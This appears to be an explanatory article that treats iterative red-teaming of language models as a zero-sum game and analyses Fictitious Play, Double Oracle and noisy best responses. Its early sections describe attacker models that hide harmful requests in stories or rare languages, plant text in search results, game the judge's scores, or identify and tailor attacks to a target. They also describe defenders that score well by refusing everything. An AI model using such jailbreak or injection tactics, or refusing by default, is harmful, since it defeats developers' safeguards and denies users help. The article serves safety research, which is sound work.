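# Randomly perturbed best-response attackers in iterative red-teaming

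## What does it mean to treat iterative red-teaming as a zero-sum game?

Red-teaming a language model means searching for failures, which are inputs that lead the model to break a rule the developer has set, so that the developer can fix them before someone exploits them. Red-teaming is iterative when search and repair alternate. An attacker, now often a second language model, looks for failures. The developer trains the first model, the defender, to withstand them, and the attacker then searches the retrained model. Does adding random noise to the attacker's choice of attack find failures sooner, and if so, does it still help when nobody can list the possible attacks?

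Both questions come from a theorem about games. *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games* (Dziwoki and Horčík, 2025) studies two classical methods that solve a game by repeatedly computing each player's best reply. In Fictitious Play, each player replies to the average of the opponent's past moves, while in Double Oracle, each replies to the opponent's strategy in the solution of the game restricted to the moves found so far. On some games with n options per player, both methods need at least n rounds. Adding noise to the payoffs before choosing each reply reduces the expected number of rounds for Fictitious Play to the order of log n. For a million options, the natural logarithm is about 14, though this figure is multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy required. The noise has to be added to every option, however, and an attacker that writes free text has no list of options.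 To apply the result to red-teaming, we also first have to say in what sense the loop of attack and repair is a game.

### The loop

A round has four steps.

1. The attacker writes a batch of inputs, often by rewording known harmful requests, and sends them to the defender.
2. A judge, usually another model, reads each input together with the defender's response and scores the pair.
3. The developer patches the defender, which in practice means training it further on the attacks and on good responses to them.
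4. The attacker searches again, now against the patched defender and usually after some training on its own successes.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit algorithm for this. The attacker and defender started as copies of the same 65-billion-parameter model, and the process began with about 2,400 hand-written prompts, some of which were kept back for evaluation. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on the prompts that had worked in the previous round, and two models scored the defender's answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers went into the attacker's training data, while answers that scored well on both counts went into the defender's training data along with their prompts. After four rounds, the rate of rule-breaking answers to adversarial prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%.

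Later systems differ mostly in when they train each side. The procedure in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) freezes the defender while the attacker trains. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an account of OpenAI's automated attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues instead updated both sides at every iteration. Their attacker plants text in one place that the defender will read during a task, such as a search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting one, and a submission that breaks the placement rules earns no reward.

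Both sides train on the judge's scores, so the outcome depends heavily on the judge. A model that writes good attacks is not necessarily a reliable judge, as *CART* (2026) points out, and different pairings of attacker and judge can steer the search towards different evidence. Each side can also exploit the scoring. An attacker can reword a harmful request until it is harmless, then be rewarded when the defender rightly answers it. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) blocked this by multiplying the score for getting past the defender by a score for how far the response still serves the original request. On 100 pairs checked by people, the judge behind the second score correlated with human ratings at 0.84. A defender can score well by refusing everything, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* mixes in benign requests and rewards the defender for helping with them.

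Attackers trained for red-teaming date from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answer them, and a classifier flag the offensive answers. The attacker drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time before training and over 40% of the time after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes. Only the attacker was trained, but the paper proposed training the attacker and the chatbot jointly, and Ge and colleagues did a version of this a year later. By 2026, Liu, Jiang and colleagues had a single model play both roles in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, and OpenAI was using about as much computation on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

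### Rows, columns and payoffs

The loop can be written as a game using a table in which each row is a defender the developer could train and each column is an attack the attacker could make. Each cell holds the attack success rate, here the share of attempts with that attack that make that defender fail. The game is zero-sum because this rate is both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. Liu and colleagues write red-teaming in this form, with one reward that the defender maximises and the attacker minimises, though Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, deny that the two sides' aims are exact opposites.

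The rows are whole models rather than single replies because of the order of play. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker moves first and the defender replies after seeing the prompt. The defender's strategy therefore has to be a rule for answering any prompt that might arrive, and a trained model is such a rule.

A single row or column is a pure strategy: one definite choice. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices. If M is the table, p the defender's probabilities over rows and q the attacker's over columns, the expected success rate is

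pᵀMq = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ M(i, j) qⱼ.

A best response is the pure strategy with the highest expected payoff against the opponent's current mixed strategy. For the attacker, that is the column with the largest entry in pᵀM, and for the defender, the row with the smallest entry in Mq. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) defines a best-response oracle as a procedure that takes the opponent's mixed strategy and returns a best response. The oracle does not show how the other strategies would have done. Training an attacker against a frozen defender roughly approximates such an oracle and takes a lot of compute. It produces one strong attacker, but no scores for the other attacks it might have used.

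An equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every finite zero-sum game has one, and that all its equilibria share the same expected payoff, the value of the game. Since algorithms seldom land exactly on an equilibrium, one settles for an ε-equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by switching. Exploitability measures the distance still to go. It adds up what the two players could gain by moving to their true best responses:

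exploitability = maxⱼ (pᵀM)ⱼ − minᵢ (Mq)ᵢ.

It is zero at equilibrium. When it is at most ε, the pair is an ε-equilibrium. Dziwoki and Horčík use this test to decide when their algorithms may stop.

### Two attacks, two defenders

Suppose attack A hides a harmful request inside a story and attack B translates it into a rare language. The developer can train one defender that is good at seeing through stories and another that is good with rare languages. The success rates (invented for the example) are these:

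| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Defender 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If each side always chooses the best reply to the other's latest move, play goes in a cycle. The attacker opens with A, so the developer deploys defender 1, which holds the attack's success rate to 0.1. The attacker then switches to B, which succeeds 0.6 of the time against defender 1. The developer answers with defender 2, and the rate drops to 0.2. But defender 2 is weak against stories, so the attacker goes back to A and succeeds 0.7 of the time. The developer then brings back defender 1, and the cycle repeats. Each patch looks like progress when it ships, but the success rate keeps running through 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7.

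Something like this does happen in training. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, call it adversarial forgetting. They replay previously successful attacks against the current defender and measure the average increase in their success rate. They say the problem gets worse when the attacker narrows to a few kinds of attack, because a defender that sees only those kinds gets little training that would maintain its older protections. Training does not have to return to where it started, however. In the GPT-Red experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender patched a strategy and recovered when the attacker found a new one, which resembles the example. But when Wallace and colleagues tested later attackers against defenders from all stages of the run, they did better than earlier attackers in almost every case, so they were accumulating skill rather than just swapping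 one trick for another like the attackers in the table.

The circle depends on a trade-off in which better protection against A means worse protection against B. If a third defender held A to 0.1 and B to 0.2, the developer would always use it, and the attacker would settle for B and 0.2. Liu and colleagues use a somewhat similar defender to prove a safety guarantee. In their reward scheme, a plain refusal always earns zero, which counts as safe but unhelpful, so the defender has a safe reply available for any prompt. At equilibrium, its response to every prompt is therefore safe, as the reward model judges safety. They also say that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The table is better read as showing defenders with limited training, each of which has weak spots.

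Now the equilibrium. Let the attacker use A with probability a and B otherwise. Its success rate is

- against defender 1: 0.1a + 0.6(1 − a) = 0.6 − 0.5a
- against defender 2: 0.7a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.5a

The developer will choose the defender with the lower attack success rate, so the attacker should make that lower rate as high as possible. One rate falls as a grows and the other rises, so the best choice is where 0.6 − 0.5a = 0.2 + 0.5a, which gives a = 0.4 and a success rate of 0.4. The developer, in turn, should make the higher of the two attacks' success rates as low as possible. If the developer uses defender 1 with probability d, attack A succeeds at a rate of 0.7 − 0.6d and attack B at 0.2 + 0.4d. Both rates equal 0.4 at d = 0.5. The attacker can therefore guarantee a success rate of at least 0.4, and the developer can keep it from going higher, so the value of the game is 0.4.

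The attacker uses A less often than B, even though A has the highest number in the table. Each player's probabilities are the ones that leave the *opponent* with nothing to gain by switching, so a player does not necessarily favour the option with their best possible outcome.

Exploitability measures how far other pairs of strategies are from equilibrium. If the attacker always uses A and the developer always uses defender 1, the attacker could gain 0.5 by switching to B and the developer could gain nothing, so exploitability is 0.5. If both sides choose by tossing a coin, the attacker has no better option, but the developer could lower the rate from 0.40 to 0.35 by always using defender 1. Exploitability is then 0.05, so this pair is quite close to equilibrium.

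### Why either side would mix

For the attacker, a mixed strategy is a population of attacks with a weight on each. A red team that only sends translated requests will lead the developer to defender 2, which fails against stories 70% of the time. Committing to a single attack is also worse for the attacker. Once the developer has adapted, A yields 0.1 and B yields 0.2, while the mix yields 0.4. Trained attackers still drift towards a single attack. In the most successful of the 2022 runs, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, instead built a population of attacker models, each standing in for a human red-teamer with a different background. They then looked for the combination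 of these models that an adapting defender could not exploit.

The defender mixes because it can't choose which attack it will face. Perez and colleagues observe that an outside adversary needs only one attack to work, while the defence has to hold against all of them. In the example, defender 1 is the best single defender, but it concedes 0.6 to an attacker who knows what to send. Mixing the two defenders lowers that to 0.4. A developer could mix by routing each conversation at random to one of several models. Most developers ship one model, and for them the mix is more useful as a measure of how much a defence could gain by not being tuned to any one attack.

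The yardstick assumes that the attacker cannot tell which defender it has drawn. If it can find out before attacking, it sends B to defender 1 and A to defender 2, and its average success rate rises from 0.4 to 0.65. GPT-Red's training allowed this kind of probing. In one run, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many did not work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to identify the model it was facing and tailor its attack.

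## How do Fictitious Play and Double Oracle work, and why can they be slow?

In the example with two attacks and two defenders, each side replied to the other's latest move, and play cycled. Fictitious Play and Double Oracle break the cycle by having each player reply to a mixture of all the opponent's moves so far, though the two methods weight that mixture differently. Both need only a best-response oracle for each player, which makes them attractive for games whose full payoff table is too large to write down.

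### Fictitious Play

George W. Brown proposed Fictitious Play in 1949 as a way for a computer to solve games, and published it in 1951. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives the version now in use:

1. Each player starts with any strategy.
2. Each player works out how often the opponent has used each strategy so far, and treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy.
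3. Both players, at the same time, play a best response to that mixture.
4. They add the new moves to the record and go back to step 2.

The result is the pair of averages, because each single move is a pure strategy and the equilibrium may not be. (Brown's own process updated the players' beliefs in a different order, as Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*.)

If the two-by-two example starts from defender 1 and attack A, the first six rounds go like this:

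| Round | Defender played | Attack played | Average share of defender 1 | Average share of attack A | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2 | B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 2 | B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 2 | B | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The developer's average has reached its equilibrium mix, but the attacker's has overshot its own, in which A has a share of 0.4. The attacker will eventually switch back to A and overshoot the other way. That run will be longer, because each new move shifts the average less as the rounds add up. Round 7 also starts with a tie, since both attacks succeed 40% of the time against an even split of defenders, and the procedure doesn't specify which one to play.

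Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in zero-sum games, the averages in Brown's procedure get ever closer to equilibrium. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) shows that if a game has many equilibria, the averages may never settle on one. Robinson's guarantee does not extend beyond zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which Fictitious Play never converges.

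### Double Oracle and PSRO

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced Double Oracle for a robot that has to cross a building unseen while an adversary chooses where to put the sensors. The robot's pure strategies are routes, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the best route against any given mix of sensor placements. The procedure is:

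1. Start a list for each player with one strategy on it.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which the players may use only the strategies on their lists.
3. For each player, find a best response, out of all the strategies in the full game, to the opponent's half of that solution.
4. Stop if the solution's exploitability is below ε. Otherwise add the best responses to the lists and go back to step 2.

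The two-by-two example takes three rounds. Starting from defender 1 and attack A, the attacker's oracle returns B. Once B is on the list, the attacker plays only B, so the developer's oracle returns defender 2. The restricted game is now the full game, so its solution is the exact equilibrium.

Double Oracle always ends, because every round before the last adds a new strategy to at least one player's list, and the number of rounds can't exceed the two players' total number of strategies. If neither oracle can improve on the current solution, no strategy in the whole game beats it, so it is an equilibrium of the whole game.

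Often nobody can compute an exact best response, but a model can be trained to approximate one. Double Oracle with trained best responses is called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Online Double Oracle* that PSRO's total running time is unknown, because the replies are only approximately best. A red team using PSRO would keep every attacker and defender it has trained, score each attacker against each defender, solve the resulting table, and train the next attacker against the mix of defenders in the solution. Under Fictitious Play, it would train the next attacker against a random draw from all the defenders so far. Either way, training is likely to take most of the running time. In the robot experiments, finding routes already took 90% or more of it. The number of rounds the method needs therefore matters most.

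### Eight rungs, or a million

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) presents a game in which Double Oracle tries nearly every strategy. Two players each choose a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one, and a tie scores 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose n − 1, which beats every other number.

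Suppose n = 8 and both players start at 0. Both oracles return 1, because it wins 2 against 0, while every number from 2 to 7 wins only 1. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both players choose 1. The best reply to 1 is 2, for the same reason, so the oracles add 2 and both players choose it. This continues until the oracles return 7 in round 7. In round 8 both players choose 7, nothing beats it, and the procedure stops. By then it has listed all eight strategies, although the equilibrium it finds uses only the number 7. Each player could gain 2 by switching in each of the first seven rounds, so exploitability stays at 4 until it drops to zero in round 8.

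Fictitious Play climbs at the same speed, because the next number up is also the best reply to an even mix of all the numbers below it. Once it reaches 7, its early moves are still part of its average strategy, and their weight shrinks only as it plays more rounds. From then on, its exploitability after t rounds is 16/t, so getting down to 0.1 takes 160 rounds.

Eight rounds is not many, but a game with a short description can have an enormous n. Zhang and Sandholm have the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. A small machine reads the digits in pairs and determines the winner. It only has to store whether the two numbers are equal so far, or differ but might still turn out to be neighbours (as 0111 and 1000 are), and if so which is ahead. This takes about three states per digit, so the machine grows in proportion to the number of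 digits k, while each player has 2ᵏ strategies. With k = 20, there are about sixty states and 1,048,576 strategies. Double Oracle needs about a million rounds if it starts from 0. With random starts it still needs about 350,000 on average, because the higher of two random numbers is on average two-thirds of the way up and the highest number on the lists never rises by more than one a round.

### Is it just bad luck with ties?

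Double Oracle leaves two choices open. The restricted game may have several equilibria, and several best responses may tie. One might suspect that the slow examples all depend on unlucky choices at these points, and some of them do. Zhang and Sandholm prove five lower bounds, each of which makes Double Oracle run for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with k:

| Game | Starting strategies | Ties | Accuracy that takes so long |
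|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the opponent's string of k digits | Any | Broken in any way | Exact equilibrium, or very nearly |
| Bigger number, with the bonus for winning by one | Random | Never occur | A fixed level, however large k is |
| Bigger number, without the bonus | Random | Worst best response every time | A fixed level, however large k is |
| Incrementing game (not zero-sum) | Worst case | Worst restricted equilibrium every time | Finer than about 1/k |
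| Matching pennies in one of k situations | Worst case | Worst choice of both kinds every time | Finer than about 1/k |

The bigger-number game with its bonus is the most damaging of these examples for Double Oracle. Guessing a string is slow only if the answer must be nearly exact, since Double Oracle is within 1/t of equilibrium after 2t rounds. Without the bonus, all higher numbers are equally good replies, and an oracle that picked among them at random would soon reach the high ones. The last result depends on adding strategies that gain the player nothing, so it no longer holds if Double Oracle adds only replies that gain some minimum amount. That rule doesn't speed up the bigger-number game, where every reply gains 2. The bigger-number game does require that players can't see each other's digits, and Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether a game where players can see everything can be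 as slow without bad luck.

They note that in practice Double Oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with too many states to enumerate. McMahan and colleagues' robot problems took between 14 and 47 rounds. On one map, Double Oracle finished in 18 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took nearly two and a half hours. Dinh and colleagues attribute such successes to equilibria that use few of the available strategies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the equilibrium of the bigger-number game uses only one strategy, and Double Oracle is still slow there. Speed also depends on how many strategies are ever a best reply. Most routes through a building are bad wherever the sensors are, so Double Oracle never adds them, whereas every number above 0 is the best reply to the number below it.

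Newer variants don't remove this problem. Online Double Oracle (Dinh and colleagues) adjusts strategy weights gradually instead of solving each restricted game outright. Its error bound depends on how many strategies it has found, not on how many exist. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Papadaki, 2026) improves on it by giving each new strategy the weight it would have received had it been on the list of found strategies from the start. Both ideas help when the list stays short, but on the ladder it grows until it includes every strategy.

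### Karlin's conjecture

The same suspicion about ties applied to Fictitious Play for decades. Robinson's argument implies that, in a game with m strategies for one player and n for the other, exploitability after t rounds falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), up to a constant. With ten strategies each, the bound is t^(−1/18), so dividing exploitability by ten could take 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) for games of any size, in which case the same reduction would take only a hundred times as many rounds.

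In rock-paper-scissors, Fictitious Play converges at the rate Karlin expected. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes play cycling through the three moves in runs of length 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. After 900 rounds, each player has used the three moves 280, 300 and 320 times, and exploitability is about 0.044. After 90,000 rounds, it is about 0.0044.

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, showed that fictitious play can converge far more slowly. In their game, one player wins 1 by matching the other's choice among n options, and wins nothing otherwise. Ties between best responses are frequent, and if an adversary breaks them, the rate can be as slow as t^(−1/n). But Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2021) proved Karlin's rate for the same game when each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference.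 *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proved the same rate for a family of games that generalise rock-paper-scissors, under any tie-breaking rule, if both players start the same way. These results suggested that adversarial tie-breaking might be the only obstacle to Karlin's rate.

Fictitious Play can converge at a rate of only t^(−1/3) even when no ties occur after the first move, as Wang showed by constructing a game with ten strategies per player. The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next, and the payoffs between copies cancel so much of the progress that each stretch proceeds almost as if Fictitious Play had just restarted.

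Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that Fictitious Play can converge at arbitrarily slow polynomial rates. They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly enlarge the game, each time adding strategies that let a long stretch of play finish and then restore the conditions for another. Each enlargement slows the rate, from t^(−1/2) to t^(−1/3), then t^(−1/4), and so on. A game with 20 strategies per player has a rate of t^(−1/4), so dividing exploitability by ten takes 10,000 times as many rounds. With 76 strategies per player, the rate is t^(−1/8), and the same reduction takes 100 million times as many rounds. After a prescribed first move, there is only one best response in every round. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

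Karlin's conjecture is therefore false with or without ties, although Dziwoki and Horčík still list it as open. Nobody knows whether a fixed tie-breaking rule can produce rates as slow as t^(−1/n), or exactly which games have Karlin's rate.

### A ladder of attacks

Red-teaming could resemble the bigger-number game if attacks formed a ladder, with each attack getting past every patch below it. An attack tailored to the latest patch would succeed slightly more often than a broader one from higher up, which corresponds to the bonus for winning by one. An attacker trained purely for success rate would then find the tailored attack. If the developer patched against only that attack, the next round would begin one rung higher, after two more training runs. The success rate before each patch would be the same on every rung, so the developer couldn't use it to tell whether the ladder had eight rungs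 or a million.

GPT-Red's attacker built up skill as it trained, so it seems to have been making progress rather than cycling through the same strategies. That doesn't tell us how much room there is to improve, and real attacks may not have a single order from weakest to strongest. Still, the number game shows one way a perfectly good attacker can waste rounds, because the exact best response is always just one step up. Keeping better track of past rounds can't fully fix this, since Hazan and Koren proved that every method limited to exact best responses is slow on some games. However, an oracle that adds noise to the payoffs before choosing will sometimes return a strategy several steps up.

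## How does perturbing the best response speed up Fictitious Play?

In the bigger-number game, Fictitious Play climbs one number at a time because the exact best reply is always the next number up. Smooth Fictitious Play (SFP) changes only the reply. Each player adds random noise to the payoff of every strategy and plays whichever strategy then comes out best. This is the perturbed best response. If p and q describe the defender's and the attacker's past play, the replies are

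- for the attacker, the column j with the largest (pᵀM)ⱼ + vⱼ
- for the defender, the row i with the smallest (Mq)ᵢ − uᵢ

Every round, the players randomly draw each vⱼ and uᵢ separately from one fixed distribution. The noise affects only the choice of reply. Dziwoki and Horčík leave it out of the stopping test, so a lucky draw can't make the test accept a poor pair of strategies as an equilibrium.

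### From noise to probabilities

One kind of noise makes the result easy to calculate. A draw from the Gumbel distribution with scale β falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/β)). Suppose the options have payoffs x₁, …, xₙ, and a player adds an independent Gumbel draw to each and takes the largest total. Then

P(option i wins) = exp(xᵢ/β) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/β).

Adding Gumbel noise to each option and choosing the one with the highest total is the same as drawing from a logit response with temperature β. Machine-learning researchers call this the Gumbel-max trick. Suppose option i's total is s. Another option j stays below s with probability exp(−exp(−(s − xⱼ)/β)). The probability of choosing option i is the product of these probabilities and the density of option i's own total at s, integrated over s. With w = exp(−s/β), the integral becomes exp(xᵢ/β) ∫ exp(−wZ) dw over all positive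 w, which is exp(xᵢ/β)/Z.

Against defender 1 in the two-by-two example, B's success rate is 0.5 higher than A's. The attacker picks B 99.3% of the time if β is 0.1, 73% if β is 0.5, and 52.5% if β is 5. As β grows, the attacker moves from almost always playing the best response to choosing between A and B almost equally often.

The same logit probabilities arise without noise if the player chooses a whole probability distribution to maximise expected payoff plus β times the distribution's entropy (a measure of how spread out it is). In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) proved that, under mild smoothness conditions, any noise distribution, not just the Gumbel, has the same effect as some fixed penalty on lopsided distributions. The converse is false, because with four or more options some penalties produce choice probabilities that no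 random noise could.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest motive for adding noise was to protect a player against an opponent who can predict the next move. A player's regret is the total that the best single strategy would have earned, in hindsight, minus the total the player did earn. In 1957 James Hannan found a rule that makes average regret vanish in the long run whatever the opponent does. As Li and Tewari (2016), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, describe it, the rule was Fictitious Play with random noise added to each strategy's total payoff so far. (Roughgarden describes it differently, as playing each strategy with probability proportional to its expected payoff.)

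Plain Fictitious Play has no such guarantee. Suppose a defender can block either of two attacks but not both. If the attacker follows a fixed rule, the defender can work out the next attack and block it every time. The attacker then earns nothing, although one of the two attacks would have got through in at least half the rounds. *Conditional Universal Consistency* uses the same argument to show that every rule with vanishing regret must sometimes randomise.

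Economists added noise for another reason. Under Fictitious Play, only the averages approach a mixed equilibrium, while the players make long runs of a single move, as in the six-round table above. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, objected that this is a poor model of how people learn to play a mixed strategy. They added a small, private random shock to each player's payoffs every round. Each player then has a definite favourite move, but the choice looks random to the opponent. They proved that in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is mixed, actual behaviour converges as well as the averages. Hofbauer and Sandholm later extended the convergence result to zero-sum games of any size.

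Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, studied the exponential rule, in which a strategy's probability is an exponential function of its payoff against the opponent's past frequencies. They showed that the rule earns nearly as much as the best reply to those frequencies would, whatever the opponent does. Roughgarden credits them, and separately the computer scientists Freund and Schapire, with the result that SFP reaches an ε-equilibrium in O(log n / ε²) rounds.

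The logarithm therefore long predates Dziwoki and Horčík's paper, which adds a statement of it in terms of oracles, with explicit constants. Hazan and Koren showed that methods using only exact best responses need at least about √n rounds on the worst games, up to logarithmic factors. Perturbing the payoffs avoids this limit but requires drawing noise for every strategy.

### Why the number of rounds grows only with log n

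The theorem applies to any payoff table with entries between 0 and 1 and at most n strategies per player. The proof treats SFP as two players using the same standard learning rule against each other.

Let Sⱼ be the total payoff that attack j would have earned against all the defenders played so far. In SFP, the attacker adds Gumbel noise to these totals and picks the attack with the largest result, so by the Gumbel-max trick it picks attack j with probability proportional to exp(Sⱼ/β). This is the exponential weights algorithm with η = 1/β. Every attack starts with a weight of 1, each round multiplies its weight by exp(η × its payoff in that round), and the attacker draws an attack with probability proportional to its weight. The defender runs the same algorithm with the signs of the payoffs reversed.

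Exponential weights has low regret. Dziwoki and Horčík take this from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, but the main argument is short. The weights add up to n at the start. After T rounds they add up to at least exp(ηS*), where S* is the total for the best single attack. In between, one round can multiply their sum by at most exp(ηg + η²/8), where g is the attacker's expected payoff in that round. (This step is Hoeffding's lemma, and it needs payoffs between 0 and 1.) If G is the sum of those expected payoffs, then

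exp(ηS*) ≤ n · exp(ηG + η²T/8)

and taking logarithms gives

S* − G ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

The log n appears because the best attack starts with only 1/n of the total weight. Its weight grows exponentially, so it needs a lead of only about (ln n)/η to match the combined weight of all the others. A larger η reduces the lead it needs but makes the attacker overreact to each round. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln n / T), which makes the right-hand side √(T ln n / 2).

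G is an expected total, so the total from the attacker's actual draws may be worse. With probability at least 3/4, it is worse by no more than √T, and the attacker's regret is then at most √T · (1 + √(ln n / 2)). The same bound holds for the defender, also with probability at least 3/4.

The players need fresh noise every round because the bound must hold against an opponent who reacts to earlier moves. Li and Tewari analyze a variant where the player tosses a coin for each past round and replies only to the rounds that came up heads. Average regret vanishes against any opponent if the player tosses new coins every round, but if the player tosses only once for each past round and keeps the result, an adaptive opponent can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The player can run this variant with an ordinary best-response oracle, but Li and Tewari's bound on its regret grows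 with n² instead of the square root of log n.

Because the game is zero-sum, the actual payoffs cancel when we add the two regrets together. What remains is the best attack's total against the defenders played, minus the best defender's total against the attacks played. Divided by T, that is the exploitability of the two players' average strategies, and so

exploitability ≤ (2 + √(2 ln n)) / √T.

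The right-hand side equals ε when T = ((2 + √(2 ln n))/ε)². Each player's bound fails with probability at most 1/4, so both hold with probability at least 1/2. If a run of T rounds hasn't produced an ε-equilibrium, the players start again. On average they need at most two runs, or 2T rounds.

### What the guarantee is worth

For ε = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Strategies per player (n) | Rounds in one run (T) | Noise scale (β) |
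|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,540 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 3,270 | 7.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,270 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 7,120 | 6.6 |

Increasing the number of strategies from a thousand to a million adds only about 60% to the number of rounds T. Improving accuracy adds far more, since halving ε multiplies T by four.

The constants are large enough to matter. On the hard games, exact best responses need at least n rounds. One run of SFP is guaranteed to be shorter than that only above about 3,660 strategies, or about 7,770 if we count the expected restarts. The bound is also uninformative when there are few rounds. Exploitability can't exceed 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and with 1,000 strategies the bound doesn't fall below 1 until round 33, whereas Ge and colleagues ran four rounds of red-teaming.

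This guarantee covers the worst case, and SFP can do better, as in the bigger-number game. Take 1,000 numbers and rescale the payoffs so that winning by exactly one is worth 1 and any other win is worth 0.75. Suppose the opponent opens with 0. The exact best reply is 1, but its lead of 0.25 is tiny compared with noise of scale 7.7, so 1 is only about 3% more likely to be played than any given higher number, and the reply is above 500 about half the time. Once the opponent's moves are spread out like this, the bonus for winning by one rarely matters, and high numbers win more often. Against evenly spread moves, the top number earns about 0.25 more per round than a middle one, which makes it about 26 times as likely to be played after 100 rounds.

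### Noise that fades and noise that stays

SFP adds noise of a fixed scale β to total payoffs, so after t rounds it has the same effect as noise of scale β/t on average payoffs. With 1,000 strategies, β/t is 0.77 after ten rounds, when the choice is close to random, and 0.0024 at the end of a run of 3,270 rounds. If one attack is better than another by 0.1 on average, the attacker is less than four times as likely to choose the better one after 100 rounds, but over 400,000 times as likely after 1,000. The players therefore explore widely at first and end up playing almost exact best responses, with no need to reduce β during the run.

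If players instead add noise of a fixed scale to the *average* payoffs in every round, as in Hofbauer and Sandholm's version, play settles at a logit equilibrium, where each player's mix is the logit response to the other's. Dziwoki and Horčík cite Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem as a proof that SFP converges to an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but it proves convergence to this perturbed one. Sayin (2022), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games*, calls the perturbed equilibrium a Nash distribution and notes that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero.

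With constant Gumbel noise of scale 0.1 on the averages, the players in the two-by-two example settle at 41.4% for attack A and 53.5% for defender 1, instead of the equilibrium's 40% and 50%, and exploitability stays at about 0.02 however long they play. The error can be larger in bigger games, because more options mean more chances for a poor one to get a high noise draw. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024) show in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* that if no payoff is larger than 1 in size, a temperature of at most ε/(2 ln n), where n is the number of strategies, keeps the logit equilibrium's exploitability within ε. For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 strategies, that limit is 0.007. The fading noise in Dziwoki and Horčík's theorem falls to that level after about 1,060 rounds.

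The noise can also fade too quickly for the proof's bound to keep improving. The theorem sets β for a run of a particular length. If the players keep the same β well beyond that length, the term ηT/8 grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, and the bound on exploitability stops improving at 1/(4β), or about 0.03 with 1,000 strategies. Roughgarden's version avoids this by shrinking the noise on the averages more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t, so the players don't have to fix the number of rounds in advance. *Consistency of Vanishingly Smooth Fictitious Play* examines whether rules like this, whose smoothing fades over time, keep the no-regret property.

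### The experiments

Dziwoki and Horčík tested SFP on four kinds of game, with ε = 0.1 and the noise scale from their theorem. They started every method from the worst possible strategies and broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered strategy. They compared SFP with ordinary Fictitious Play and with anticipatory Fictitious Play, in which each player predicts the opponent's next reply and responds to a record that includes it. They also tested the anticipatory method with added noise.

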